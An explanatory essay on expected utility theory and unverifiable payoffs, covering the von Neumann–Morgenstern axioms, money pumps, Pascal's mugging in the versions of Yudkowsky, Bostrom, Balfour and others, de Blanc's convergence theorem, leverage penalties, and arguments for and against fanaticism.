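# Expected utility, unverifiable payoffs and the standard of rational success

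## Expected utility and payoffs that cannot be checked

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose when the results of an act are uncertain. It holds that a person should weight the utility of each possible result by its probability and prefer the option with the highest total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to one's ends. Under the theory, a large enough payoff can outweigh a low probability of getting it. Philosophers disagree about how far to follow that reasoning, and the question becomes harder when nobody will ever learn whether the gamble succeeded.

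Suppose a diplomat spends her career setting up a secure communication channel between two nuclear-armed states, so that officers on both sides can talk in a crisis before anyone launches a missile. The channel will most likely make no difference. The governments may ignore it, or there may never be a crisis in which they need it. If it does make a difference, it will prevent a war that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. But if no war comes, no one will be able to tell whether the channel was the reason. She could have become a doctor instead and known many of the people she helped. Was her choice rational, and what would it mean to call it a success?

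### Weighing outcomes by their chances

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The diplomat's credence that her channel will one day prevent a war might be one in ten thousand. A *prospect* is an option described as a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Its *expected value* is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

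Suppose a donor must choose between a charity that is certain to save one life and another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. If each life counts as one unit of value, the safe charity has an expected value of 1 and the risky one has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A donor who maximizes expected value gives to the risky charity, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also has an expected value of 10, as does a 0.01% chance of saving 100,000. The probability of success can keep shrinking without lowering the expected value, as long as the payoff grows in proportion.

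The rule goes back to Blaise Pascal, who used it to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, says one reason for its appeal is that a gamble averages out to its expected value over many repetitions. A foundation that backed thousands of separate 1% bets could expect to save about ten lives per bet. The diplomat has one career, so this argument gives her much less reason to follow the rule.

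The rule is questionable even for money. Someone who would go hungry without their last dollar should not stake it on an even chance of two. Most people would also take $100 for sure over a coin toss between $50 and $150, which does not seem foolish. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should maximize the expectation of the *utility* of their wealth, which rises more slowly as they get richer. *Expected utility* is the same probability-weighted sum, but of an agent's utilities, which need not rise in proportion to value.

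That freedom makes expected utility a weaker requirement than expected value. A donor's utility might be the square root of the number of lives saved. Saving one life for certain then has a utility of 1, while a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which has a utility of about 31.6, has an expected utility of about 0.32. This donor therefore picks the safe charity, and maximizes expected utility in doing so, despite thinking it better to save 1,000 people than one. The donor would switch to the risky charity only if its chance of success were above about 3.2%, whereas someone who maximizes the expected number of lives saved would switch above 0.1%.

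With the square root, utility grows more slowly but still without limit. At a 1% chance, the same donor takes the gamble once the promised payoff exceeds 10,000 lives, and at one in a million, once it exceeds a trillion. Only a bounded utility function, one with a ceiling, lets the donor refuse a sufficiently unlikely gamble however large the promised payoff.

### What the axioms require

Why should anyone's preferences take this form at all? The best-known answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning prospects with stated probabilities, and it has four axioms:

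- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence:** if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes the same chance of a further outcome C into both.

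The theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they maximize the expectation of some utility function. The preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit.

In the charity example, we can set the utility of saving nobody at 0 and the utility of saving 1,000 people at 1. The utility of saving one person is then the chance of saving 1,000 people that the donor considers exactly as good as saving one person for sure. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists. It is 0.1% for a donor who simply counts lives and about 3.2% for the square-root donor. If the alternative to saving one person for sure is a 1% chance of saving 1,000, the first donor takes the chance and the second saves the one person, though both satisfy the axioms.

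So the theorem does not determine whether the diplomat should take the job. Buchak separates two readings of "maximize expected utility". It can mean "given your utility function, maximize its expectation", or "have preferences that some utility function fits". The axioms are equivalent only to the second, looser reading.

Continuity is one of two axioms that have drawn particular criticism. Many people say that no chance of losing their life, however small, would be worth $10, which conflicts with the axiom. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Continuity does not settle who is right about the diplomat's problem, because the axiom concerns fixed outcomes and a shrinking chance of the bad one, while the diplomat faces a fixed small chance of a payoff that may be arbitrarily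 large.

The standard case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the encyclopedia's version, there are 100 numbered tickets. The first option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people choose the first. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the second, although the change affects both options equally. The switch violates independence, but many people see nothing irrational in it.

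The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, and the diplomat has no such probabilities to start from. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to cases like hers. He showed that if a person's preferences between ordinary acts obey a longer list of axioms, those preferences determine both a utility function and a single set of credences. Her "one in ten thousand" is then part of a coherent description of her, but it may still be unfounded. Expected utility theory covers only whether her beliefs, desires and choices fit together; other standards are needed to judge whether the beliefs are reasonable.

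### Stochastic dominance and money pumps

Some comparisons require only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, not a full utility function. One prospect *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level. Suppose a fair coin toss decides how many lives each of two programmes saves. The northern programme saves one life on heads and three on tails. The southern programme saves two on heads and one on tails. Both are certain to save at least one life, and both have a 50% chance of saving at least two. Only the northern programme can save three, so it dominates, even though the southern programme does better if the coin lands heads.

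Few decision theorists would choose a dominated option, but neither charity dominates the other. The safe one is more likely to save at least one person, and the risky one is more likely to save 1,000.

A *money pump* is a series of choices in which an agent's preferences lead to a worse result than one that was available. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 because of the rank, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the academic also prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays much more. The academic bribes the dean with $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post, then pays another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and a third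 $20 to get the full professorship back. The academic now has the original job offer and $60 less.

The obvious objection is that anyone who saw all this coming would stop at the assistant post. Gustafsson answers it by changing the order of the offers. The dean begins by asking for a small fee to settle the full professorship at once. If the academic refuses, he offers the associate post in its place, and if the academic refuses that too, the assistant post. The academic reasons backwards:

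1. At the last step I would take the assistant post over the full professorship.
2. So refusing the associate post means getting the assistant post, which I like less. I would take the associate post.
3. So refusing to pay the fee means getting the associate post, which I like less than the full professorship minus a small fee.

The academic pays, although he or she could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing three times. Foresight did not prevent the loss, and this time the cyclic preferences are more clearly to blame. Some philosophers reply that a resolute person could plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan, but Gustafsson rejects this reply. He is convinced by money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to a money-pump argument.

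### Why nobody may ever know

The expected-utility sum does not depend on whether anyone finds out what happened. If the diplomat wants to know that she was right, she can count that knowledge as part of a good outcome. If she cares only about people staying alive, preventing a war has the same utility whether or not she knows she did it. An *unverifiable payoff* is one that the agent will never be able to observe, or never be able to trace to the act. A payoff can be unverifiable for four reasons, and several often apply at once.

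**The payoff comes too late.** A forester who plants oaks for timber in 150 years will not live to see it. Somebody else will, and may even find the planting records, so a late payoff is not necessarily hidden from everyone. Payoffs are harder to check over thousands of years. A historian might see that an institution had survived from our time but be unable to say what would have happened without it.

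The payoff of a decision can occur where the person deciding will never observe it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, imagines launching a colony ship at nearly the speed of light toward a very distant group of galaxies. By the time the colonists arrive, the expansion of the universe will prevent any message of theirs from ever reaching Earth. Whether the ship is worth building for their sake depends on whether the universe continues beyond what we can observe, so that question is worth arguing about. One reader objected under the post that it is not, because someone who believes the universe stops there expects all the same experiences as everyone else.

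When the payoff is a harm prevented, it can be hard to check whether the action produced it. Military deterrence is the classic case. An attack may never come because the threat worked, or because the adversary never meant to attack or could not. *Dancing in the Dark* (Sweijs and Bertolini, 2023) gives the example of Taiwan, which China had not invaded at the time of writing. American deterrence might explain that, but so might a lack of motive or means, or troubles at home. Since nobody can rerun history without the threat, the best an analyst can do is show that the adversary had the motive, means and opportunity and held back after the threat, then argue that an attack would otherwise have been likely. Even then, scholars often have to settle for a "plausible" or "probable" explanation.

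**The act only shifted a probability.** Suppose the diplomat's channel cuts the chance of war over some period from 2% to 1%. We would expect about 99 of 100 such periods to stay peaceful with the channel and about 98 without it, so she can learn almost nothing from one peaceful period about whether the channel made a difference. The same problem arises when everyone can see the good outcome. A campaigner who raises a bill's chance of passing from 50% to 51% can watch it pass and still not know whether the campaign made the difference.

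### Improbable, unverifiable and unfalsifiable

"Nobody will ever know", "it probably isn't true" and "nothing could count against it" are different complaints. Each can apply without the others, though the first is easily mistaken for either of the other two.

A lottery win is improbable, with perhaps one chance in ten million, but the draw shows whether a ticket has won, and a winner can collect the prize.

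If its makers have tested the design well, the colony ship has an unverifiable payoff that is quite likely to occur. We can also have evidence about whether the colonists will go on living after we lose touch with them. If similar ships kept breaking down within sight of Earth, for example, that would count heavily against their survival. Yudkowsky calls this kind of belief belief in the "implied invisible". We believe general laws because observations support them, and those laws imply that things do not vanish when we can no longer detect them. Believing that a monster ate the ship once it was out of range would add an invisible event that no evidence supports. This reasoning applies less well to the diplomat's case, because nobody has laws of crisis behaviour nearly as well tested as the laws of physics.

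An *unfalsifiable claim* is one that no obtainable observation would count strongly against. One example is the claim that an even number of raindrops fell on Rome in the year Caesar died. No payoff depends on it, its probability is about one half, and nothing we could find would count against it. Such claims can still be true or false. *The Fabric of Real Things* gives the example that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake, which is false although we will never be able to test it.

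A claim about deterrence can be falsifiable even when the payoff can't be verified. A government may never be able to confirm that its threat kept the peace, but an attack tomorrow would refute the claim that the threat was sure to work. More modest claims are harder to refute. If the diplomat says only that she halved a 2% risk, even a war would be weak evidence against her, because it would be only twice as likely if she had left the risk unchanged as if she had halved it. She would need other evidence, such as whether officers answer the line during exercises.

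All three features can also occur together. Yudkowsky imagines invisible demons who will torture an enormous number of victims, somewhere nobody can check, if a person ever says the word "Niblick". The story is extremely improbable, its payoff is unverifiable, and if it were true, we would still hear nothing from the demons. But someone who multiplies stakes by probabilities cannot dismiss it just because it is unlikely. When a stranger makes a similar threat and asks for money, the problem is called Pascal's mugging.

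## Pascal's mugging and the size of the mugger's promise

The case first appeared in Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. He claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he has access to the much larger world containing the computer.

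The stranger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, uses the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for repeated operations. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat it, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. Even 3↑↑↑3 is too large to write out in ordinary digits, because the known universe has far too few atoms to write with.

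The mugger is almost certainly lying. Yudkowsky suggests writing the probability that he isn't as a decimal point, then as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths by that probability still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3 expected deaths from refusing, which far outweigh any good that five dollars could do elsewhere.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger, though he couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation. A person can dismiss the mugger as a philosopher out for quick money. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI built to calculate such probabilities and act on the result, which would have no instinct to dismiss the mugger, even if someone tried the mugging as a joke.

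### Bostrom's bargain

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) brought the case into an academic journal and made Pascal the victim. In his dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun proposes a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will bring back double its contents tomorrow, or ten times its contents. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. This offer fails because the wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal thinks he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100, since he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

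The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal counts utility in happy days, without any upper limit, and neither dislikes risk nor discounts the future. The bargaining goes as follows:

1. Pascal's credence that the mugger has the powers is one in a quadrillion.
2. The mugger asks for Pascal's credence that he has the powers and will also keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion.
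3. They agree that 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal.
4. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would therefore be a fair deal, with an expected gain of one day for a price of one day.
5. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the price.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives up his wallet. If he made a mistake, it was probably at step 2, where he committed himself to a credence before hearing the promise. Earlier, he had lowered his credence when the promise grew from 100 livres to 20,000, but he could no longer do that once he had named one figure for every possible promise.

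Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God because even a small chance of an eternity in heaven outweighs any finite loss. It depends on an infinite payoff. Half of infinity is still infinity, so a very unlikely heaven has the same expected value as a likely one. A different god might reward only atheists, and Yudkowsky thinks it is easy to argue that such infinite values cancel out. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses infinite numbers that do shrink when multiplied by a small probability, so a less likely heaven is worth less. In Bostrom's story of the mugging, Pascal also has doubts about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", so rejecting infinite values does not avoid the problem.

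### Why a larger promise can outrun doubt

For the mugger to win against any degree of doubt, three things have to be true:

- **The stakes can grow without limit.** Twice as many lives or happy days are always twice as good, or at least there is always some promise that is better by any given amount.
- **The victim's credence is never zero.** A person with a credence of zero could never learn that the mugger was honest, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting credence, and zero multiplied by anything is zero.
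- **Credence falls more slowly than the stakes rise.** Otherwise a larger promise is not a better offer.

Bounded utility functions conflict with the first premise. The third is the least obvious, since credence can easily fall fast enough to offset the growing promise. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who refuses to name his odds in advance. He instead gives the mugger a formula, by which his credence in a promise of *x* happy days is one in 1,000,000 × (*x* + 1,000). The expected gain is then always less than a millionth of a day, whatever the mugger promises.

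Yudkowsky argues that Solomonoff induction, one respected way of setting credences, doesn't let them fall like this. It is a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. It measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each additional binary digit, or bit, halves the starting probability. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe starts at about one in a million. The penalty depends on the program's length, not on its running time or the number of people in the world it describes.

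A few symbols are enough to describe 3↑↑↑↑3. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) shows why this is a problem, using smaller numbers. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol lives, which is 1 followed by 100 zeros. We could reply that his story, with its higher universe and its own laws of physics, must take more than 332 bits to describe. Its probability is then below one in a googol, and the offer is worth less than one expected life. If he instead offers a googolplex of lives, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros, the same reply works only if the story takes about a googol bits to describe, even though he has changed just one word of it.

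Bostrom's mugger promises a small payoff by this standard. He offers a thousand quadrillion, or 10¹⁸, and Yudkowsky is willing to put the chance that a stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. A complexity penalty can offset that promise if the victim hears it before stating his credence.

Pascal's formula would also stop the larger promises, but it is unclear whether he can justify it. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the mugger introduces a boss who will supply 2ˣ more muggers, each promising the same *x* days. Pascal sees only a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance that the mugger is serious about these other people, but with these extra muggers the sum of possible gains grows without limit even after he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion. He chooses a steeper formula, but admits that his only reason is to avoid that result.

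### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the problem in 2006 with several people, including the mathematician Peter de Blanc. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that it does not depend on anyone making a promise. He considers an agent facing an unknown environment, which takes a whole number as input and returns another. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new one. De Blanc makes two main assumptions:

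- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits the results so far, and some computable function sets a positive lower limit on each of these probabilities.
- The agent's utility is unbounded, and its size is always at least as great as that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every new input is undefined. The proof compares how fast probabilities shrink with how fast utilities can grow. It numbers all computer programs and defines B(*n*) as the largest number that any of the first *n* programs outputs for the new input. B(*n*) exceeds any computable function for infinitely many values of *n*. The lower limit on the probabilities is computable and so is its reciprocal, so B(*n*) exceeds that reciprocal infinitely often.

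De Blanc then builds, for each *n*, a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and gives the new input a utility with absolute value at least B(*n*). For infinitely many of these hypotheses, the probability multiplied by the absolute value of the utility is at least 1, so the expected utility sum cannot converge. So under de Blanc's assumptions about probability, a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded.

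The theorem gives the agent no reason to pay the mugger, because the expected utility of refusing is also undefined, as is the expected utility of ordinary actions such as having lunch. The agent can therefore no longer use expected utility to choose what to do.

De Blanc (2009) later extended the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly, in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, which also lists ways to avoid it. The simplest may be to use a bounded utility function. Others are to consider fewer hypotheses or to use a utility function that no computer can calculate. For example, if utility equals the complexity of what the agent perceives, utility is unbounded but its expectation is finite. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, which de Blanc compares to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family.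 If utility depends on more than perceptions, expected utility might or might not converge.

The theorem rules out a combination of assumptions, so someone who likes unbounded utility can keep it and give up a different assumption. People sometimes misread the theorem as proof that unbounded utility is inconsistent, and LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's post, warns against this. Even where expected values diverge, there may be other ways to compare options. *Evaluating the Infinite* notes that some decision theorists keep unbounded utilities and rank such prospects without giving each a number.

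### A penalty for claims of great influence

Complexity need not be the only reason to doubt the mugger. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that a random person's claims about what they could do to vast numbers of victims should have little correlation with whether those victims exist. Yudkowsky developed this into what he later called a *leverage penalty*. If N people exist, only a few can have sole control over the fate of the other N − 1, so before looking at any evidence, your chance of being one of those few is roughly one in N.

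Suppose the mugger offers to save N lives for five dollars. If your credence that he will do it is one in N, the expected benefit is one life, however large N is. Now suppose he provides evidence that is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he isn't. Your credence rises to about a billion in N, and the expected benefit rises to about a billion lives. So the value of paying depends on the strength of his evidence, not the size of his promise.

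This penalty does not stop anyone from believing that they can affect a very large future. Yudkowsky supposes for the sake of argument that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived on Earth. He roughly estimates the prior probability of being in such a position at 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior would take about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes supply around a megabit every second, so looking around a room on Earth can be enough.

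Someone with a credence of one in a googolplex that the mugger's promise is true would need about a googol bits of evidence to take it seriously, more than any human brain can receive. Yudkowsky imagines the mugger tearing open the sky to reveal himself at a keyboard. This person would still believe that he was lying, even while people screamed in the street. Yudkowsky calls such a person a "Muggle", after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books. A Muggle would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted every observation perfectly if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex, because the theory would give us too much influence.

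Yudkowsky points out that the objection is weaker than it looks, because the victim's behaviour responds to the evidence even though their belief barely moves. After the sky opens, the victim still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but pays anyway because saving a billion lives in expectation is worth five dollars. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability was a mistake and rethink how he had arrived at it.

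The leverage penalty has other gaps. In 2007 a commenter had the mugger threaten to create an even larger number of suffering pigs. A pig never has to decide whether to pay a mugger, so it is less clear that its existence makes your position improbable. Yudkowsky later suggested counting all the points in a network of causes, whether or not they are people. Haggling also causes trouble. If five dollars buys N lives at a credence of one in N, then a penny buys N/500 lives at a credence of 500 in N, and each offer is worth one expected life. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty, which should also make the expected-utility sum converge. He described the proposal as weak and the problem as still open.

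### Contrary promises and motives to lie

The mugger might be lying in a way that makes payment harmful. He might kill the people only if you pay, or someone else might save them because you refused. Several of Yudkowsky's early readers argued that these possibilities cancel out the chance that paying saves lives. Yudkowsky answered that they would have to cancel it exactly. The statement "pay me or they die" is at least slightly better evidence for that threat than for its opposite, and a slight difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still enormous.

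In Bostrom's example, Pascal's credence that paying will bring him 10¹⁸ days of happiness is one in 10¹⁶. If refusing might bring the same reward, paying is worth a day of happiness only if his credence that paying will bring it is higher by at least one in 10¹⁸. For paying to be worth less than a day, the two credences must match to within about 1%, and Pascal could reasonably say that he can't tell them apart that finely. If the mugger promises 3↑↑↑↑3 days, they must match to more decimal places than anyone could write.

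Hiller and Hasan still defend the reply, which they model on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. In their dialogue, a stranger asks about the other people in the alley, any of whom might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. The mugger has mentioned one fantastic possibility that favours handing over the wallet, but not the similar possibilities that favour keeping it. The stranger concedes that some of these possibilities may be objectively more likely than others, but sees no reason for Pascal, given what he knows, to favour either side as a whole.

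That seems right about how little Pascal knows. But the calculation needs both sides to have exactly equal probabilities, and having no reason to favour either side may not justify assigning them. Hiller and Hasan limit the reply to cases with this symmetry. They would not use it to excuse pointless driving, for example, because emissions are more likely to do harm than good.

A further argument doesn't need the two sides to balance. Hiller and Hasan point out that a powerless swindler is much more likely to ask for a wallet than a being who can create quadrillions of happy days and would have no obvious need for one. By Bayes' theorem, the request is evidence against the mugger's powers. If it makes them 1,000 times less likely, Pascal's credence in them falls from one in 10¹⁶ to one in 10¹⁹. The promised 10¹⁸ days then have an expected value of a tenth of a day, so he should keep his wallet.

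But the mugger can multiply his promise by 1,000 and be back where he started. The motive to lie would stop him for good only if it made each promise less believable in proportion to its size. This is partly plausible, since a liar can add zeros without effort. One of Yudkowsky's readers would be slightly less worried by a threat to kill ten people than by a threat to kill one, and would ignore a threat to kill a million. Yudkowsky replied that the first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and couldn't assume it was unlikely just because it would kill so many people. But his example is a physical event, whereas a threat is a claim that someone can make up. Larger threats do deserve more scepticism, but a liar's motives give no obvious reason for that scepticism to grow in proportion to a number like 3↑↑↑↑3.

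Even showing that refusing has the higher expected value may not help. If Pascal keeps his wallet because a hidden benefactor is slightly more likely to reward refusal, remote possibilities still determine his decision. When a reader suggested that the difference might favour refusing, Yudkowsky answered that the problem would be the same.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story after Pascal has lost his wallet. A friend advises him to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated his expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him plan against future muggings.

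### A mugging without magic

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a dialogue by the philosopher Dylan Balfour (2021), a stranger in a present-day pub asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer. This mugger relies on research about *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The descendant learns from papers the stranger hands him that Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at any time, about ten quadrillion people could live in the future.

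The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also runs the only laboratory close to a vaccine, and it needs another £2 to keep its electricity on. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the rest of the story one in a million. The combined credence is one in a quadrillion, so buying the pint saves ten expected lives. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out later anyway. That leaves a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days at the stranger's figure of 20,000 days per life (he says 200, which is a slip), and Pascal buys the pint.

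This mugger doesn't need stakes that grow without limit, because ten quadrillion lives are already a lot compared with the price of a beer, so de Blanc's theorem has no bearing on him. But he can't raise his offer when Pascal becomes more sceptical. If Pascal had put both credences at one in a trillion, the pint would have been worth about 0.17 seconds of life after allowing for later extinction. The argument therefore depends on whether one in a quadrillion is a reasonable credence for such a story, and Pascal makes up both of his figures on the spot.

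Balfour's mugger then tells Pascal that, even if nobody asks him for anything, possible effects on the future will now determine his choices. In the mugger's example, Pascal chooses between two grocery shops. Driving to one takes him past an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal replies that shopping there could also do good, because its packaging is light blue and the other shop's is bright orange. His custom would help keep it open, and a future leader who shopped in those calmer surroundings might avoid a rash decision. He suggests treating such stories as if they balanced out. The mugger answers that they are unlikely to balance exactly, and that even the smallest difference in the risk of extinction will usually outweigh everything else about the choice. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these risks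 do cancel, and reject Balfour's conclusion.

Yudkowsky would not count these cases as Pascal's muggings in his original sense. He meant the name for cases in which the promised payoff grows faster than a complexity penalty lowers its probability, and he regrets that people now apply it to any high-stakes charitable appeal, even when the probability is not low.

### A mugger and a moonshot

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers. In *Mugger*, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will prevent a quadrillion deaths in another dimension. In *Moonshot*, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She asks for your pocket change and will release the medicine in return if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would refuse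 the man and accept the warlord's offer, and he expects many people would do the same.

We already take precautions against very unlikely events. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of aviation, where engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights. Most people admire pilots who train for emergencies they will probably never face. But with millions of flights a year, such training is likely to save someone eventually, so the example supports a policy of training all pilots more strongly than it supports taking a single bet like Moonshot.

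If Kaczmarek is right to accept one offer and refuse the other, the size of the probability cannot be the reason. His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles would be a rare event in a world that works as we think it does, while the spell could work only if we were badly wrong about the world. He calls an outcome outlandish if it occurs only in models of the world that together have a tiny share of a person's credence, and argues that a rational person may ignore such outcomes.

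He first considers letting people ignore any outcome that would greatly change their picture of the world, but this leads to bad decisions when they are unsure which picture is right. Suppose that turning on a device in your garage will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true. If you find the theories equally likely, you should not turn it on, even though the disaster would be far-fetched under the rival theory. So an outcome can count as outlandish only if it depends on models that the person hardly believes.

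Most writers on Pascal's mugging assume that it succeeds if and only if *fanaticism* is true, the thesis that any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a good enough outcome. Kaczmarek disagrees, arguing that a fanatic could ignore the mugger with the spell and still take every long shot that fits a credible model of the world.

Kaczmarek's rule still needs a threshold for how little credence makes a model negligible. But credence in a model can rise, so unlike Yudkowsky's Muggle, a person who had been ignoring magic can start to take it and its implications seriously if the sky opens. The rule also permits people to ignore the outlandish without requiring it, so paying the mugger is not necessarily irrational. It doesn't protect against ordinary lies, since the warlord might dump the medicine in the ocean regardless of the weather. It also doesn't settle whether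 Pascal should buy the pint in Balfour's pub, because plagues, vaccines and unpaid electricity bills all fit our usual picture of the world.

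## Arguments that a large enough payoff always wins

*Fanaticism* is the thesis that for any value *v* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite value *V* such that a chance *p* of *V*, with a value of zero otherwise, is better than *v* for certain. A fanatic would therefore reject the excuse that the chance of Pascal's mugger delivering is too small to matter, whatever he promises. How large *V* must be depends on *v* and *p*, so Balfour's Pascal can't work out from the thesis alone whether ten quadrillion future lives are enough to justify buying a pint. According to a matching thesis about losses, accepting any loss for certain is better than running a tiny risk of a sufficiently greater one.

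Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives an example called Dyson's Wager. You have $2,000 to donate. One charity will spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to build computers out of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, as the physicist Freeman Dyson once suggested. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers could run human minds living blissful lives forever. There is a tiny chance that the research will succeed only because of your donation, bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence.

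Wilkinson supposes that this chance could be as low as one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰). If each life counts equally, the research still has the higher expected value once the prize exceeds 10¹⁰⁰ lives, so the prize doesn't have to be infinite. An infinite prize at the same odds would be better still, by stochastic dominance.

### Expected value and expected utility

The same calculation works at any odds. A chance *p* of a prize has a higher expected value than *v* for certain whenever the prize is worth more than *v*/*p*. If value has no upper limit, there is always such a prize, so anyone who maximizes expected value must accept fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a person who maximizes expected value can therefore avoid fanaticism only if value has a ceiling.

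Someone can maximize expected utility without being fanatical. Suppose a donor's utility from saving *n* lives is *n*/(*n* + 1,000), which rises with *n* but never reaches 1. Saving one life is worth about 0.001 to her. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth 0.005, so she prefers that gamble to saving one person for certain. But a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is worth less than 0.000001, so she would always choose the bednets over it. Her preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The square-root donor, whose utility has no upper limit, would fund the positronium research if the possible payoff were more than 10²⁰⁰ lives.

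Most people find fanaticism very hard to believe. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a reason to distrust the intuition against fanaticism, but they don't show that fanaticism is true. Wilkinson therefore looks for arguments that would persuade someone who doesn't already maximize expected value.

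### A chain of small steps

Carlsmith's essay *On expected utility, part 2* supposes that you find saving some number of people for certain exactly as good as tossing a coin that saves twice as many on heads and nobody on tails. Saving one person is then as good as a 50% chance of saving two. Saving two is as good as a 50% chance of saving four, so saving one is also as good as a 25% chance of saving four. After seven tosses, saving one person is as good as a roughly 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is more likely to succeed and would save more people, so you should prefer it to saving one person for certain.

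If you accept every single toss but reject the whole chain, you can be led to pay for a gamble you already had. Suppose you hold a ticket that saves fifteen people if a coin lands heads twice. You would rather have a ticket that saves five people if the first toss lands heads, so you pay a dollar to swap. The coin lands heads, and five people are now sure to be saved. But you prefer one toss to save fifteen over saving five for sure, so you pay another dollar to get your original ticket back.

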